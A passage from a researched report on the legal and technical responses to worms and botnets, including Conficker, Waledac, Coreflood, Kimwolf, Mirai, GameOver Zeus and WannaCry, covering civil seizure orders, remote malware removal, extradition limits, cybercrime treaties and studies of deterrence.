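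Asghari and colleagues recommend installing security updates by default, including on unlicensed copies of Windows, although updates would not have stopped Conficker from spreading through weak passwords.

### The reward and the raids in Ukraine

Microsoft offered $250,000 through its reward programme for information about Conficker's author. The offer received more publicity than the Working Group, which was announced on the same day. In June 2011 the security news site KrebsOnSecurity reported that the reward was still available.

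That month Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced that it had helped break up a gang that had used Conficker to distribute fake antivirus software and had taken $72 million. IT World Canada reported that the SBU had carried out 19 raids and interviewed 16 people. The FBI said only that there were "indications" that the gang had used a Conficker variant as one way to deliver its software. KrebsOnSecurity pointed out that the SBU's photograph of the seized computers was identical to one the agency had published the previous autumn after a different operation.

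The raids cannot explain why the botnet shrank, because it had begun shrinking months earlier. Asghari and colleagues think the worm had run out of vulnerable machines.

The link between the gang and the worm's author was also weak. Asghari and colleagues write that nearly a million people bought the fake antivirus program that Conficker installed, but that figure probably covers the gang's whole business, which also tricked people with fake virus scans on websites. Version C was active at just over a million addresses in April 2009, so almost every owner of an infected computer would have had to pay for Conficker alone to account for the sales.

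American courts punished two people who had processed the gang's credit-card payments. Mikael Sallnert, a Swede, was arrested in Denmark and sentenced to four years in prison in 2012. He had begun processing payments in August 2008, three months before Conficker appeared, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Payment Processor for Scareware Cybercrime Ring Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison*. In 2015, Austrian police arrested Alexander Mihailovski, a Belarusian, in Vienna, and he also received four years. He was only the second foreigner prosecuted over the scheme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Belarus Native Involved in Credit Card Processing ‘Scareware’ Scheme Sentenced* (2017). Neither announcement mentions Conficker, and nobody appears to have stood trial for writing it.

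Fear of the police may still have limited what the author did. According to the journalist Mark Bowden, who wrote a book about the worm, most experts had come to believe that Ukrainian criminals built Conficker for theft and found it "too hot to use" once it had attracted worldwide attention (Bekker, 2019, *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned*). If so, they were deterred even though the police had not publicly identified anyone. But much of that attention came from the campaign to block the domains, which had also made the botnet harder to use.

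Version A contained another possible sign that the author had the law in mind. It checked for a Ukrainian keyboard so that it could spare those computers, and some analysts thought he wanted to avoid breaking the law where he lived. The check made the worm no less dangerous to other countries, and he removed it from version B five weeks later.

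## Lawsuits, seizure orders and remote clean-ups, 2010 to 2026

In February 2010 Microsoft used a civil court to force a registry to cooperate, which the volunteers who blocked Conficker's domains had been unable to do. Microsoft's target was Waledac, the spam program that Conficker had installed on some machines the year before. Waledac ran on hundreds of thousands of computers, and Microsoft estimated that it could send 1.5 billion messages a day.

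### How Microsoft sued people it could not name

Microsoft knew which domains Waledac used but not who controlled them. The case went as follows:

1. On 22 February Microsoft sued "John Does 1–27" in a federal court in Virginia. American courts accept such placeholders when a plaintiff does not yet know the defendants' names.
2. It claimed that the defendants had broken federal laws on computer intrusion, spam and trademarks, and had trespassed on its property. Microsoft had to show that it was a victim itself, and pointed out that its Hotmail service had received about 651 million Waledac messages in under three weeks.
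3. It asked for a temporary restraining order without notice to the defendants. Federal rules allow this if waiting to hear the other side would cause immediate and irreparable harm. A warning would have let Waledac's operators move to new domains.
4. The judge agreed the same day and ordered Verisign, which runs the .com registry, to disable 277 names. It did not matter that many of the registrars who had sold them were in China.
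5. Microsoft then tried to notify the defendants by email and by publishing the court papers online. Nobody came to court, so the judge ruled against them by default that autumn and gave Microsoft the domains, which it could point to a sinkhole.

Waledac machines could also pass orders to each other, and security researchers disrupted that channel at the same time.

None of this required an arrest. The judge only had to find that Microsoft would probably win and that delay would do more harm than the order, whereas a criminal court must be sure that a particular person committed a crime.

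The procedure's weakness is that nobody argues the other side. Under federal rules, the plaintiff must normally deposit money to compensate anyone the order wrongly harms, but that does not prevent the harm. In 2014 Microsoft obtained control of more than 20 domains belonging to No-IP, a Nevada company whose free web addresses were popular with malware operators. Microsoft meant to block only the malicious addresses, but according to No-IP, about four million addresses belonging to 1.8 million customers stopped working. Microsoft blamed a technical error, returned the domains within days, and acknowledged in a settlement that No-IP had not knowingly helped criminals.

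### Coreflood and the stop command

The FBI and the Justice Department went further in April 2011 by sending commands to infected machines. Coreflood, which stole banking passwords, had infected more than two million computers over almost a decade. Prosecutors in Connecticut combined a civil suit against 13 unnamed defendants with criminal warrants for five command servers. A court order then let a non-profit run a substitute server. When an infected computer in the United States contacted it for instructions, the server sent Coreflood a command to stop running.

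Coreflood's developers had built a stop command into the malware. The command deleted nothing, so each time the owner restarted the computer, Coreflood started again, contacted the server and received the command again. This gave antivirus companies time to update their removal tools while nobody could use Coreflood to steal passwords.

Requests from American machines fell from nearly 800,000 on 13 April to fewer than 100,000 about ten days later. Part of that drop occurred because the command stopped the program from running, and a stopped program sends no requests. The figure therefore shows that the thieves had lost control, but it doesn't measure how many computers were clean.

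Critics objected that the government was running commands on the computers of people who had done nothing wrong. Prosecutors replied that the FBI had tested the command, that the server would not read anyone's files, and that owners could opt out. They compared the operation to a police officer closing a door that a burglar had left open. The FBI was more cautious about deleting Coreflood, and obtained written consent before sending about 19,000 uninstall commands to computers at some two dozen organisations.

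### One warrant for many districts

The FBI needs a search warrant to delete malware from a computer without the owner's consent. Until December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure generally allowed magistrate judges to issue warrants only for property in their own districts. The United States has 94 federal districts, so a nationwide clean-up could have required dozens of applications.

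The amended rule lets one judge authorise remote access to damaged computers in five or more districts. Senator Ron Wyden objected that a single warrant could let the government hack a huge number of victims, perhaps damaging their machines. The Justice Department answered that the amendment changed only which judge could hear an application. Investigators still had to show probable cause and make reasonable efforts to notify the owners.

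The FBI used this power against a version of the PlugX malware that spread between computers on infected USB drives. American prosecutors said that the Chinese government had paid the hacking group Mustang Panda to develop this version. By 2023 its controllers had abandoned one of their command servers, and the French security company Sekoia took over the server's internet address for $7. Infected computers at between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses contacted it every day.

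PlugX also had a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command and obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024. In January 2025 it announced that it had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. It left computers abroad to other governments, and France offered those governments the same method. The command cleaned computers but not USB drives, so an infected drive could reinfect a cleaned computer.

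In November 2026 the FBI and its partners removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers that spread it, including hacked websites, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. Ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment, bought access from its operators. Cleaning the servers and seizing the American domains stopped those websites from infecting more visitors. The Shadowserver Foundation worked with internet providers to notify the owners of computers that were already infected.

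### Foreign registries and peer-to-peer networks

An American judge can give orders to Verisign but not to the registry for Russia's .ru domains. Malware authors can avoid American court orders by using foreign domains or a peer-to-peer network like Conficker's.

The infected machines in GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords, took orders from each other. If that failed, they tried a changing list of domains, some ending in .ru. In June 2014 the FBI and its partners fed the machines false information about their peers so that they lost contact with the criminals. A court ordered American registries to redirect the domains they controlled and American internet providers to block the .ru names. Six weeks later the Justice Department told the court that all or nearly all of the active infected computers were in contact only with the government's substitute server.

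The method took much more work than drawing up a list of .com names, and it relied on a mistake in the malware's design. Conficker's version C, which accepted only signed files from its peers, would have been harder to disrupt.

### How long takedowns last

The table compares four operations using the best available counts. The counts measure different things, so they are useful for tracking one botnet over time but not for ranking botnets by size.

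| Botnet | Takedown | Size around the takedown | Later count | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rustock | March 2011 | 1.6 million addresses | About 700,000 three months later | None known |
| Coreflood | April 2011 | Nearly 800,000 requests from US machines in a day | Under 100,000 after about ten days | None known |
| Kelihos | September 2011 | 41,000 computers | About 110,000 in a successor by March 2012 | Within months |
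| Emotet | January 2021 | 1.6 million computers over nine and a half months | About 130,000 in the first four months after its return | After ten months |

Rustock is the clearest case of a takedown that lasted without an arrest. It was one of the world's largest sources of spam until Microsoft, again using a civil suit, had US marshals seize its command servers from American hosting companies. Worldwide spam fell by about a third within days. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information about the operators, but nobody appears to have been charged. The 700,000 addresses still infected in June were contacting Microsoft's sinkhole instead of Rustock's operators.

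Emotet's takedown was at least as thorough. Police in eight countries seized its servers, Ukrainian police arrested two people, and German police sent infected computers an update that uninstalled the malware on 25 April 2021. That November, another botnet, TrickBot, began installing Emotet on machines it already controlled. Emotet then infected computers at roughly a fifth of its previous monthly rate, so the takedown reduced the damage even after the malware returned. But cleaning every infected machine could not stop people who still had the source code from infecting others.

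Kelihos provides some evidence against the view that defence was mainly responsible for stopping malware. Researchers disrupted Kelihos, the successor to Waledac, in 2011, 2012 and 2013, but new versions followed each time. In April 2017 Spanish police arrested Pyotr Levashov, a Russian on holiday in Barcelona, while the FBI used a warrant under the amended Rule 41 to redirect the infected machines. Levashov later admitted running both Kelihos and Waledac, and Kelihos did not return. Because the arrest and the takedown came together, either could explain why it didn't, but the earlier takedowns had failed while Levashov was free. He was a well-known spammer whom Russia had left alone, and police could reach him only because he travelled.

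Broader evaluations suggest that lasting success is rare. *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 2015) studied a decade of spam from 260 internet providers in 60 countries. Most botnet takedowns reduced spam at first, but few had a long-term effect, and some that reduced spam worldwide were followed by increases in particular countries.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern after police seized websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. The first wave of seizures, in December 2022, cut attacks by 20% to 40% for at most about six weeks. More than half the seized sites returned, typically within a day, although with far fewer visitors. A second wave the following spring had little measurable effect.

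### Kimwolf

Kimwolf was a much larger test of the same approach. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that it appeared in October 2025 and had spread to more than two million devices by January 2026, although Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026) puts the figure at more than one million. Most of the infected devices were cheap Android TV boxes. The operators rented them out for denial-of-service attacks, the largest of which reached a record of nearly 30 terabits per second.

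Kimwolf used residential proxies to get around the home routers that should have protected these devices, as routers had protected personal computers from worms like Blaster. Residential proxies are services that send their customers' traffic through other people's home connections, which let Kimwolf's operators reach devices that were invisible from outside the home network. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, some TV boxes came with a debugging feature switched on that let anyone on the same network install software without a password.

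Companies attacked Kimwolf before the police did. Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru* reports that the network operator Lumen blocked traffic to more than 550 command servers used by Kimwolf and its parent botnet, Aisuru, over four months, but the botnets' operators usually had new ones running within hours. Aisuru had grown from about 50,000 active devices a day to almost 200,000 in September 2025, just after American authorities dismantled a rival called RapperBot. That looks like displacement, since the botnets competed for similar devices.

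On 2 January 2026 the security firm Synthient disclosed the weakness that Kimwolf was using to spread. KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) reported that the disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but that other botnets copied its method. Later that month Google took legal action to seize domains belonging to IPIDEA, one of the largest residential proxy networks (Reuters, *Google disrupts large residential proxy network*, 2026). In July Google worked with the FBI and Lumen against another such network, NetNut (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks*, 2026).

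Kimwolf's operators also damaged their own botnet before the police acted. In February they tried to connect 700,000 infected devices to I2P, a volunteer-run anonymity network, as a backup in case they lost their command servers. I2P normally had only tens of thousands of computers, and the sudden influx cut off many of its users. Synthient's founder, Benjamin Brundage, told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the operators had lost more than 600,000 devices through a mistake around the same time.

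The main seizure came on 19 March, when American investigators used warrants to take domains and servers from Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Unlike the PlugX operation, the announced measures did not include deleting malware from the devices.

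That day Canadian police searched the Ottawa home of Jacob Butler, 23, and in May they arrested him. American prosecutors charged him with aiding and abetting computer intrusion, which carries up to ten years in prison. They say internet addresses, account records, payments and messages connect him to Kimwolf. KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026) points out that the person behind Kimwolf had done little to separate his real and criminal identities. In August, CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reported that Butler had been extradited to the United States.

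### Did the attacks fall?

Cloudflare, which protects more than a fifth of the web, counts the denial-of-service attacks it blocks. Its figures for the first half of the year (Cloudflare (2026)) imply that attacks of more than one terabit per second rose sixfold immediately after the March seizure, from about 130 in the first quarter to 805 in the second. They fell by 69% to 251 in the third quarter, a drop that Cloudflare (2026) called "possibly a reflection" of the action against the four botnets.

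The quarterly figures don't isolate the takedown's effect. These attacks rose sharply from the first quarter to the second, then fell in the third, which still had almost twice as many as the first. Butler's arrest came between the peak and the decline, as did most of the effects of Operation PowerOFF, a 21-country campaign in April that targeted over 75,000 customers of denial-of-service websites and led to four arrests. The decline could be a delayed effect of the takedown, the arrest or PowerOFF, or an ordinary fall after an exceptional quarter.

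Smaller attacks became more common in the meantime. Cloudflare blocked an average of about 5,300 network attacks an hour in the first half of 2026 and 8,200 an hour in the third quarter, when nearly all were under one gigabit per second. New botnets also appeared. The takedowns may have reduced the largest attacks, but they did not reduce the total number of attacks.

Meanwhile, someone had built a version of Kimwolf that was harder to seize. Infected devices look up their command server in a directory on the Ethereum blockchain, a ledger copied across thousands of computers, and use the anonymity network Tor as a backup. No registry controls those records, so the kind of order Microsoft obtained against Verisign would not work. Unit 42 found this version on 3 February, six weeks before the March seizure, and attributes the change to two takedowns the previous December. CyberScoop reported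 that it was unclear whether the original operators had built it.

The new version still needs devices to infect. Unit 42 says that switching off the debugging feature, or limiting it to a USB cable, removes Kimwolf's main way of infecting them. A manufacturer could do that before selling a TV box, and it would work whichever directory the malware used to find its commands.

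## Mirai's authors and suspects beyond reach, 2014 to 2026

American prosecutors named the people behind two of the most damaging botnets of the 2010s. They charged Evgeniy Bogachev in 2014 with running GameOver Zeus, but he stayed in Russia and has never faced trial. The three young Americans who built Mirai in 2016 pleaded guilty the next year and received probation. Yet GameOver Zeus never recovered from its 2014 takedown, while criminals were still building botnets from Mirai's code in 2025.

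### Factory passwords on cameras and routers

Mirai mainly infected security cameras, video recorders and home routers. Many accepted logins from anywhere on the internet and still had their factory passwords. An infected device tried random addresses until another device answered, then tried user names and passwords from a list in Mirai's code. When a pair worked, it reported the address and password to a server that Mirai's operators controlled. A program there logged in and installed Mirai, and the newly infected device began scanning. Mirai therefore spread like a worm, although a central server installed each copy.

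*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) followed the outbreak for seven months. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. If it started from one device, the number of infections doubled 16 times in those 20 hours, or once every 75 minutes, about half the published speed of Code Red.

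Mirai used a crude method to break into devices, trying passwords from a list. Antonakakis and colleagues count 46 passwords on the list, 26 of them for cameras and video recorders, including "666666". As with Code Red, restarting a device removed Mirai but not the weakness it used, and some owners had no way to change the password. Even so, the French hosting company OVH reported attacks of more than one terabit per second, then the largest on public record, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*.

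### An author who published his code to protect himself

Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman first used Mirai against servers for the video game Minecraft and later leased it to others, according to Risk and Resilience Hub. At the end of September 2016, about two months after the outbreak began, Jha posted the source code on a hacking forum. According to his plea agreement, he wanted plausible deniability. If police found the code on his computer, he could claim to have downloaded it.

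Jha's fear of punishment thus led to more harm. By the end of November, 600,000 devices were infected, at least twice as many as before. Rival groups modified the code and competed for the same devices. One version targeted a flaw in home routers as well as guessing passwords, and its attempts to infect Deutsche Telekom customers' routers knocked about 900,000 customers offline.

The total then fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017, more than nine months before the three men pleaded guilty, so their punishment cannot explain the decline. The attention did not deter them either. Between December 2016 and February 2017 they infected over 100,000 more devices with other malware, mostly to commit advertising fraud.

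The journalist Brian Krebs had named Jha and White in January 2017, after a four-month investigation (KrebsOnSecurity (2018)). In September 2018 a judge in Alaska sentenced all three men to five years' probation, 2,500 hours of community service and $127,000 in restitution. The sentence also required them to keep working with the FBI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance*. A New Jersey court later gave Jha six months of home confinement and ordered him to pay $8.6 million for attacks on Rutgers University.

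The deal resembled the one with Melissa's author, and it was useful. Packet Storm's *Mirai Botnet Creators Praised For Helping FBI Wont Serve Prison Time* reports that prosecutors credited the three with helping in the 2017 operation against Kelihos. But nobody could withdraw Mirai's code from circulation. Aisuru, Kimwolf's parent botnet, was built from it, and Kimwolf's largest attack was nearly thirty times the size of the one on OVH.

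An earlier arrest might have kept the code private. Police would have needed to catch Jha within about two months of Mirai's appearance, but arrests took an average of 14 months in Pompon's collection of malware cases. Safer passwords would have worked against every version that relied on guessing passwords, whoever ran it. Britain has banned easily guessed factory passwords on new consumer devices since April 2024, but older devices remain in use.

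### A reward for a man whose address was known

The FBI spent two and a half years identifying Bogachev, according to IBTimes UK's *Gameover Zeus cybercrime kingpin Evgeniy Bogchev has $3m FBI bounty*. On 2 June 2014 prosecutors in Pittsburgh unsealed a 14-count indictment against him (The Washington Times, 2014) and announced the takedown of his botnet. Kopytoff's *Hacker ring dismantled after stealing $100 million* (2014) reported that his gang had stolen more than $100 million.

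In February 2015 the United States offered up to $3 million for information leading to Bogachev's arrest or conviction. It was the highest American bounty in a computer-crime case at the time, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Slaps $3 Million Bounty on Wanted Russian Hacker Bogachev*. The wanted notice, reproduced on ccinfo.nl, lists his last known home as Anapa, on the Black Sea, and boating as something he enjoys.

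Lack of information was therefore not the main obstacle. Microsoft obtained the name of Sasser's author by offering a reward, and German police could then arrest him. Even if an informant had given the FBI Bogachev's exact address, the FBI would still have needed Russian police to arrest him or Bogachev to leave the country.

The takedown of GameOver Zeus worked even though Bogachev was not in custody. A new version appeared within weeks but stayed far smaller than the original. Unlike Mirai's authors, Bogachev had not published the program that ran his peer-to-peer network, so other criminals could not simply start their own copy.

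### How a country becomes a safe haven

Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens. China's laws do the same, Brazil's allow it only in narrow cases, and Germany extradites its nationals only to other EU countries and international courts. A country that refuses to extradite its citizens can still try them itself for what they did abroad. Bogachev is safe because Russian authorities have chosen not to prosecute him, although Russian law allows such trials and makes it a crime to write malware.

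A government has several reasons to tolerate someone like Bogachev. His victims were mostly foreigners, and foreign police hold much of the evidence. The government may also want his skills or his access. The Dutch security company Fox-IT found that someone had used GameOver Zeus to search computers in Georgia, Turkey and Ukraine for secret documents. That does not prove that Bogachev worked for the state, but it suggests what a government could gain by leaving him alone.

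Many ransomware gangs keep their side of this unspoken bargain by making their programs stop on computers with Russian language settings. The first version of Conficker had similarly spared computers with Ukrainian keyboard layouts.

This protection ends when suspects leave the country, as it did for Levashov in Barcelona. Vladimir Dunaev, a Russian who helped develop TrickBot, was stranded in South Korea when the pandemic disrupted travel and his passport expired. South Korea extradited him to the United States in 2021, and he received five years and four months in prison. Vyacheslav Penchukov, a Ukrainian whose gang used an earlier version of Bogachev's malware, stayed free for ten years after American prosecutors charged him, until Swiss police arrested him in Geneva in 2022.

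These cases give suspects a reason to stay in their home countries, but that is a much milder penalty than prison. Even those given long sentences may not serve them in full. Roman Seleznev, a Russian payment-card thief whom American agents seized in the Maldives in 2014, received 27 years but went home in a prisoner exchange in August 2024.

Russia showed that it could act when it wanted to. On 14 January 2022 its security service, the FSB, announced that it had searched 25 addresses and detained suspected members of the ransomware gang REvil, acting on information from the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and the cooperation collapsed. Russian courts eventually convicted eight suspects, largely over stolen payment-card data. Four went free in 2025 because they had already spent so long in custody.

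### Two cybercrime treaties

Two treaties are meant to make cooperation less dependent on such moments. The Council of Europe was still drafting the Budapest Convention when ILOVEYOU spread, and opened it for signature in 2001. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which began as a Russian proposal, opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025.

Both treaties require members to outlaw breaking into computers and damaging data or systems, which covers releasing a worm. Both also provide for urgent requests at any hour and for quick preservation of electronic evidence while a formal request is under way. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) describes these duties for the UN treaty. Quick preservation would give investigators more time before companies delete their logs.

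| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 2004 | Not by December 2026 |
| Members | More than 75 countries | 96 signatories, 3 ratifications, 40 needed |
| United States | Member | Has not signed |
| Russia and China | Never joined | Signed, but have not ratified |
| If a country will not extradite its own citizen | It must refer the case to its prosecutors on request | The same |
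| Grounds for refusing help | Political offences, or harm to sovereignty, security or other essential interests | Harm to similar interests, or suspected persecution |

The UN figures come from Propp (2026), *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. Russia had stayed out of the Budapest Convention partly because one clause lets investigators obtain data stored abroad with the consent of whoever lawfully controls it, without asking the government there.

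A treaty can fix the legal gap that protected ILOVEYOU's author, but it would do much less to help bring Bogachev to trial. If Russia ratified the UN convention and refused to extradite him, it would have to send his case on request to Russian prosecutors, who could still decline to charge him.

The countries that have ratified the UN convention have also limited what they promise. *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, an entry in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, lists Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, all of which rejected the clause that would let another member take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Azerbaijan will punish interference with data only if it causes serious harm. Vietnam will use the convention as a basis for extradition only with countries that do the same.

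Russia plans to submit the treaty to its parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations it has not yet specified, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. Russia and China have also proposed a protocol with more offences. Russia's draft covers extremism, and China's covers using AI to spread false information (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). Offences that broad would give democracies more reason to refuse requests for cooperation, including those about ordinary malware.

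The Budapest Convention is still gaining members from outside Western Europe. Kazakhstan ratified it in October 2026 and has also signed the UN treaty (Lifenews.kz's *Казахстан укрепляет международное сотрудничество в борьбе с киберпреступностью* (2026)).

### Police against attack-for-hire websites

The best evidence that enforcement can reduce computer crime comes from booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks for as little as a few dollars a month. Most customers have little technical skill, and many are teenagers. Each week's attacks result from thousands of separate decisions, so researchers can check whether the number of attacks changes after the police act.

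Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, used five years of attack records to do this. Their model predicts the number of attacks in a given week from the long-term trend and the time of year. It then adds a term for the weeks after a police action:

log(expected attacks) = trend + season + *β* · (1 after the action, 0 otherwise)

If *β* is zero, the action made no difference. If it is −0.5, attacks were 39% below the number the model would otherwise predict, because e^(−0.5) is about 0.61. The model is a better test than comparing one week with the next, because attacks also rise and fall with school holidays.

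Arrests reduced attacks for only about two weeks, and sentences had no widespread effect, according to a summary by Glasgow City of Science and Innovation. Actions against the whole market had a longer effect. Attacks fell for 13 weeks after Hack Forums, a large hacking site, closed its booter section in 2016. They fell by about a third for at least ten weeks after the FBI seized 15 booter websites in December 2018.

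Other studies found that the 2018 seizures had a weaker effect. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) reports only a temporary reduction in traffic, and one booter soon returned under a new domain. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu and colleagues) estimates that recovery took about six weeks, the same as after the larger seizures of December 2022.

Vu and colleagues compared four sets of records for the 2022 seizures. Two come from Hopscotch and AmpPot, which are networks of decoy servers that attackers try to use to amplify their traffic. The third comes from NETSCOUT, a company that collects attack alerts from its customers, and the fourth consists of the totals that booters advertise. The percentages in the table are calculated from the study's coefficients. The final column shows the results of the same test for Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown.

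| Records | Attacks per week before and after | Change after the 2022 seizures | Change at Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | No clear change |
| NETSCOUT (amplified and similar attacks) | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | No clear change |

The fall after the seizures was statistically significant in all four. But in two of them, attacks had fallen by about as much the previous Christmas. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit on what the police achieved. The estimates are also imprecise. The Hopscotch figure, for example, is compatible with a fall of anywhere from 3% to 62%.

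The seizures had a more lasting effect on the sellers. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 23 never returned. One operator wrote that his illegal income was "risky and unsustainable", and another was soon advertising for programming work. But all 11 booters in the second wave came back, perhaps because the less committed operators had already left.

### Warnings for young users

The cheapest measure, an advertising campaign, may have worked best. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts aimed at young men who searched for booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks. The adverts warned that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months, while attacks on other countries, the comparison group, continued to rise. The apparent effect vanished soon after the adverts stopped, and later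 campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

In 2022 the NCA also set up fake booters that warned people who registered. The sites received about 7,000 visits in two months and were mostly inactive after about a week. Still, more Hack Forums users feared arrest than five years earlier, when users had mocked the skills of British police.

These results support Nagin's view that the perceived chance of being caught matters more than the severity of the sentence. They apply only partly to worm authors. Many booter customers wrongly believed they were acting legally, and adverts could reach them because they searched for a service. Someone writing a worm usually knows it is a crime and may never make a search that would trigger an advert.

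A temporary fall in offending also helps less against worms than against booters. Attacks drop with each customer who stops using a booter, but one undeterred worm author can still reach every vulnerable machine.

The evidence applies better to people who spread malware to rent out the infected machines, as the operators of Mirai and Kimwolf did. Fewer customers would make that business less profitable. Warnings might also reach future authors while they are still attacking game servers, which is how Mirai's authors began. The NCA's adverts started the month Jha, White and Norman pleaded guilty, and only people in Britain saw them.

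## EternalBlue and WannaCry, 2017

In April 2017, about six months after Paras Jha published Mirai's source code, an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. Four weeks later WannaCry, a worm built around EternalBlue, encrypted the files on more than 200,000 computers and demanded a ransom to unlock them. US prosecutors could charge the men who wrote Mirai, but the NSA had developed EternalBlue, and American law allowed the agency to use it.

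### From secret tool to worm

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that let an attacker run code on another computer without a password. The NSA used it for more than five years, according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post report reprinted in the Daily Herald. Early versions crashed so many targets that employees called it EternalBlueScreen, and they needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft, but the agency kept it secret. One former employee called the intelligence gathered with EternalBlue "unreal".

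| Date | Event | Time before WannaCry |
|---|---|---|
| By spring 2012 | The NSA is using EternalBlue | About five years or more |
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish their first NSA tools | Nine months |
| Between August 2016 and March 2017 | The NSA warns Microsoft about the flaw | Two to nine months |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch | 59 days |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 28 days |
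| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry begins to spread | |

How the Shadow Brokers got the tools is still unclear. Fortune (2016) reported that investigators doubted early theories that the tools came from a leaker like Edward Snowden or a Russian break-in at NSA headquarters. The FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor accused of taking almost the whole library of NSA hacking tools. He was in custody when the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, and prosecutors never publicly accused him of supplying the group. In 2019 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison for keeping classified information, but no prison sentence could remove the tools from circulation, as was also true of Mirai's code.

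Owners had 59 days to install the patch, more than twice as long as Blaster's victims had. But the Shadow Brokers' leak saved the attackers time because it included finished exploits. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, found that skilled developers typically took 22 days to turn a newly found flaw into a working exploit.

The NSA had not designed EternalBlue to spread by itself, so WannaCry's creators added code that scanned the infected computer's own network and random internet addresses for unpatched machines. The worm needed the same port as Sasser. Many internet providers blocked that port for home customers, but this did not protect computers inside an organisation from each other. Large Windows networks were among the worst affected.

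### The exemption for intelligence agencies

American courts convicted the people who wrote the Morris worm and Melissa under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Section 1030(f) of the act exempts "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by American law enforcement or intelligence agencies. Britain and Australia have similar rules. British ministers can issue warrants allowing intelligence agencies to hack computers, though a judge must normally approve them. Australian law protects the staff of its signals intelligence agency from liability for certain computer operations abroad.

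Such exemptions do not bind foreign countries, which could still treat an NSA intrusion as a crime, but the agency's employees run little risk of prosecution while they stay in the United States. Bogachev is similarly protected in Russia, although he stole for himself and they work under legal supervision.

The exemption in section 1030(f) also covers only the use of an exploit. American law does not generally require anyone who finds a flaw to report it, so a private researcher could have kept the same secret for five years. Repealing the exemption would have given the NSA less reason to keep EternalBlue but would not have obliged it to tell Microsoft. Releasing WannaCry was already a crime in most countries, and a stricter ban on worms would not have addressed the stolen exploit unless it also restricted what governments could store.

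### How American agencies decide what to disclose

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose each secret software flaw it knows about. "Equities" are the competing interests of the agencies involved, some of which want to exploit a flaw while others want to protect computers that have it. The NSA made these decisions internally for years before the Obama administration brought in other agencies in 2014.

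Six months after WannaCry, the Trump administration published the rules as the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. The procedure has four main steps:

1. An agency that learns of a newly discovered flaw, not yet publicly known, submits it to the secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. Other agencies explain whether the flaw matters to them and why.
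3. A review board decides whether to disclose it. Threatpost lists members including the CIA and the FBI, but also departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Energy.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the software's maker within seven business days when possible, according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017).

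The charter also requires an annual public report. But a critic quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) said that any administration could change the process "with the stroke of a pen", because it was policy, not law. In May 2017, a group of senators had introduced a bill to give the process a legal basis.

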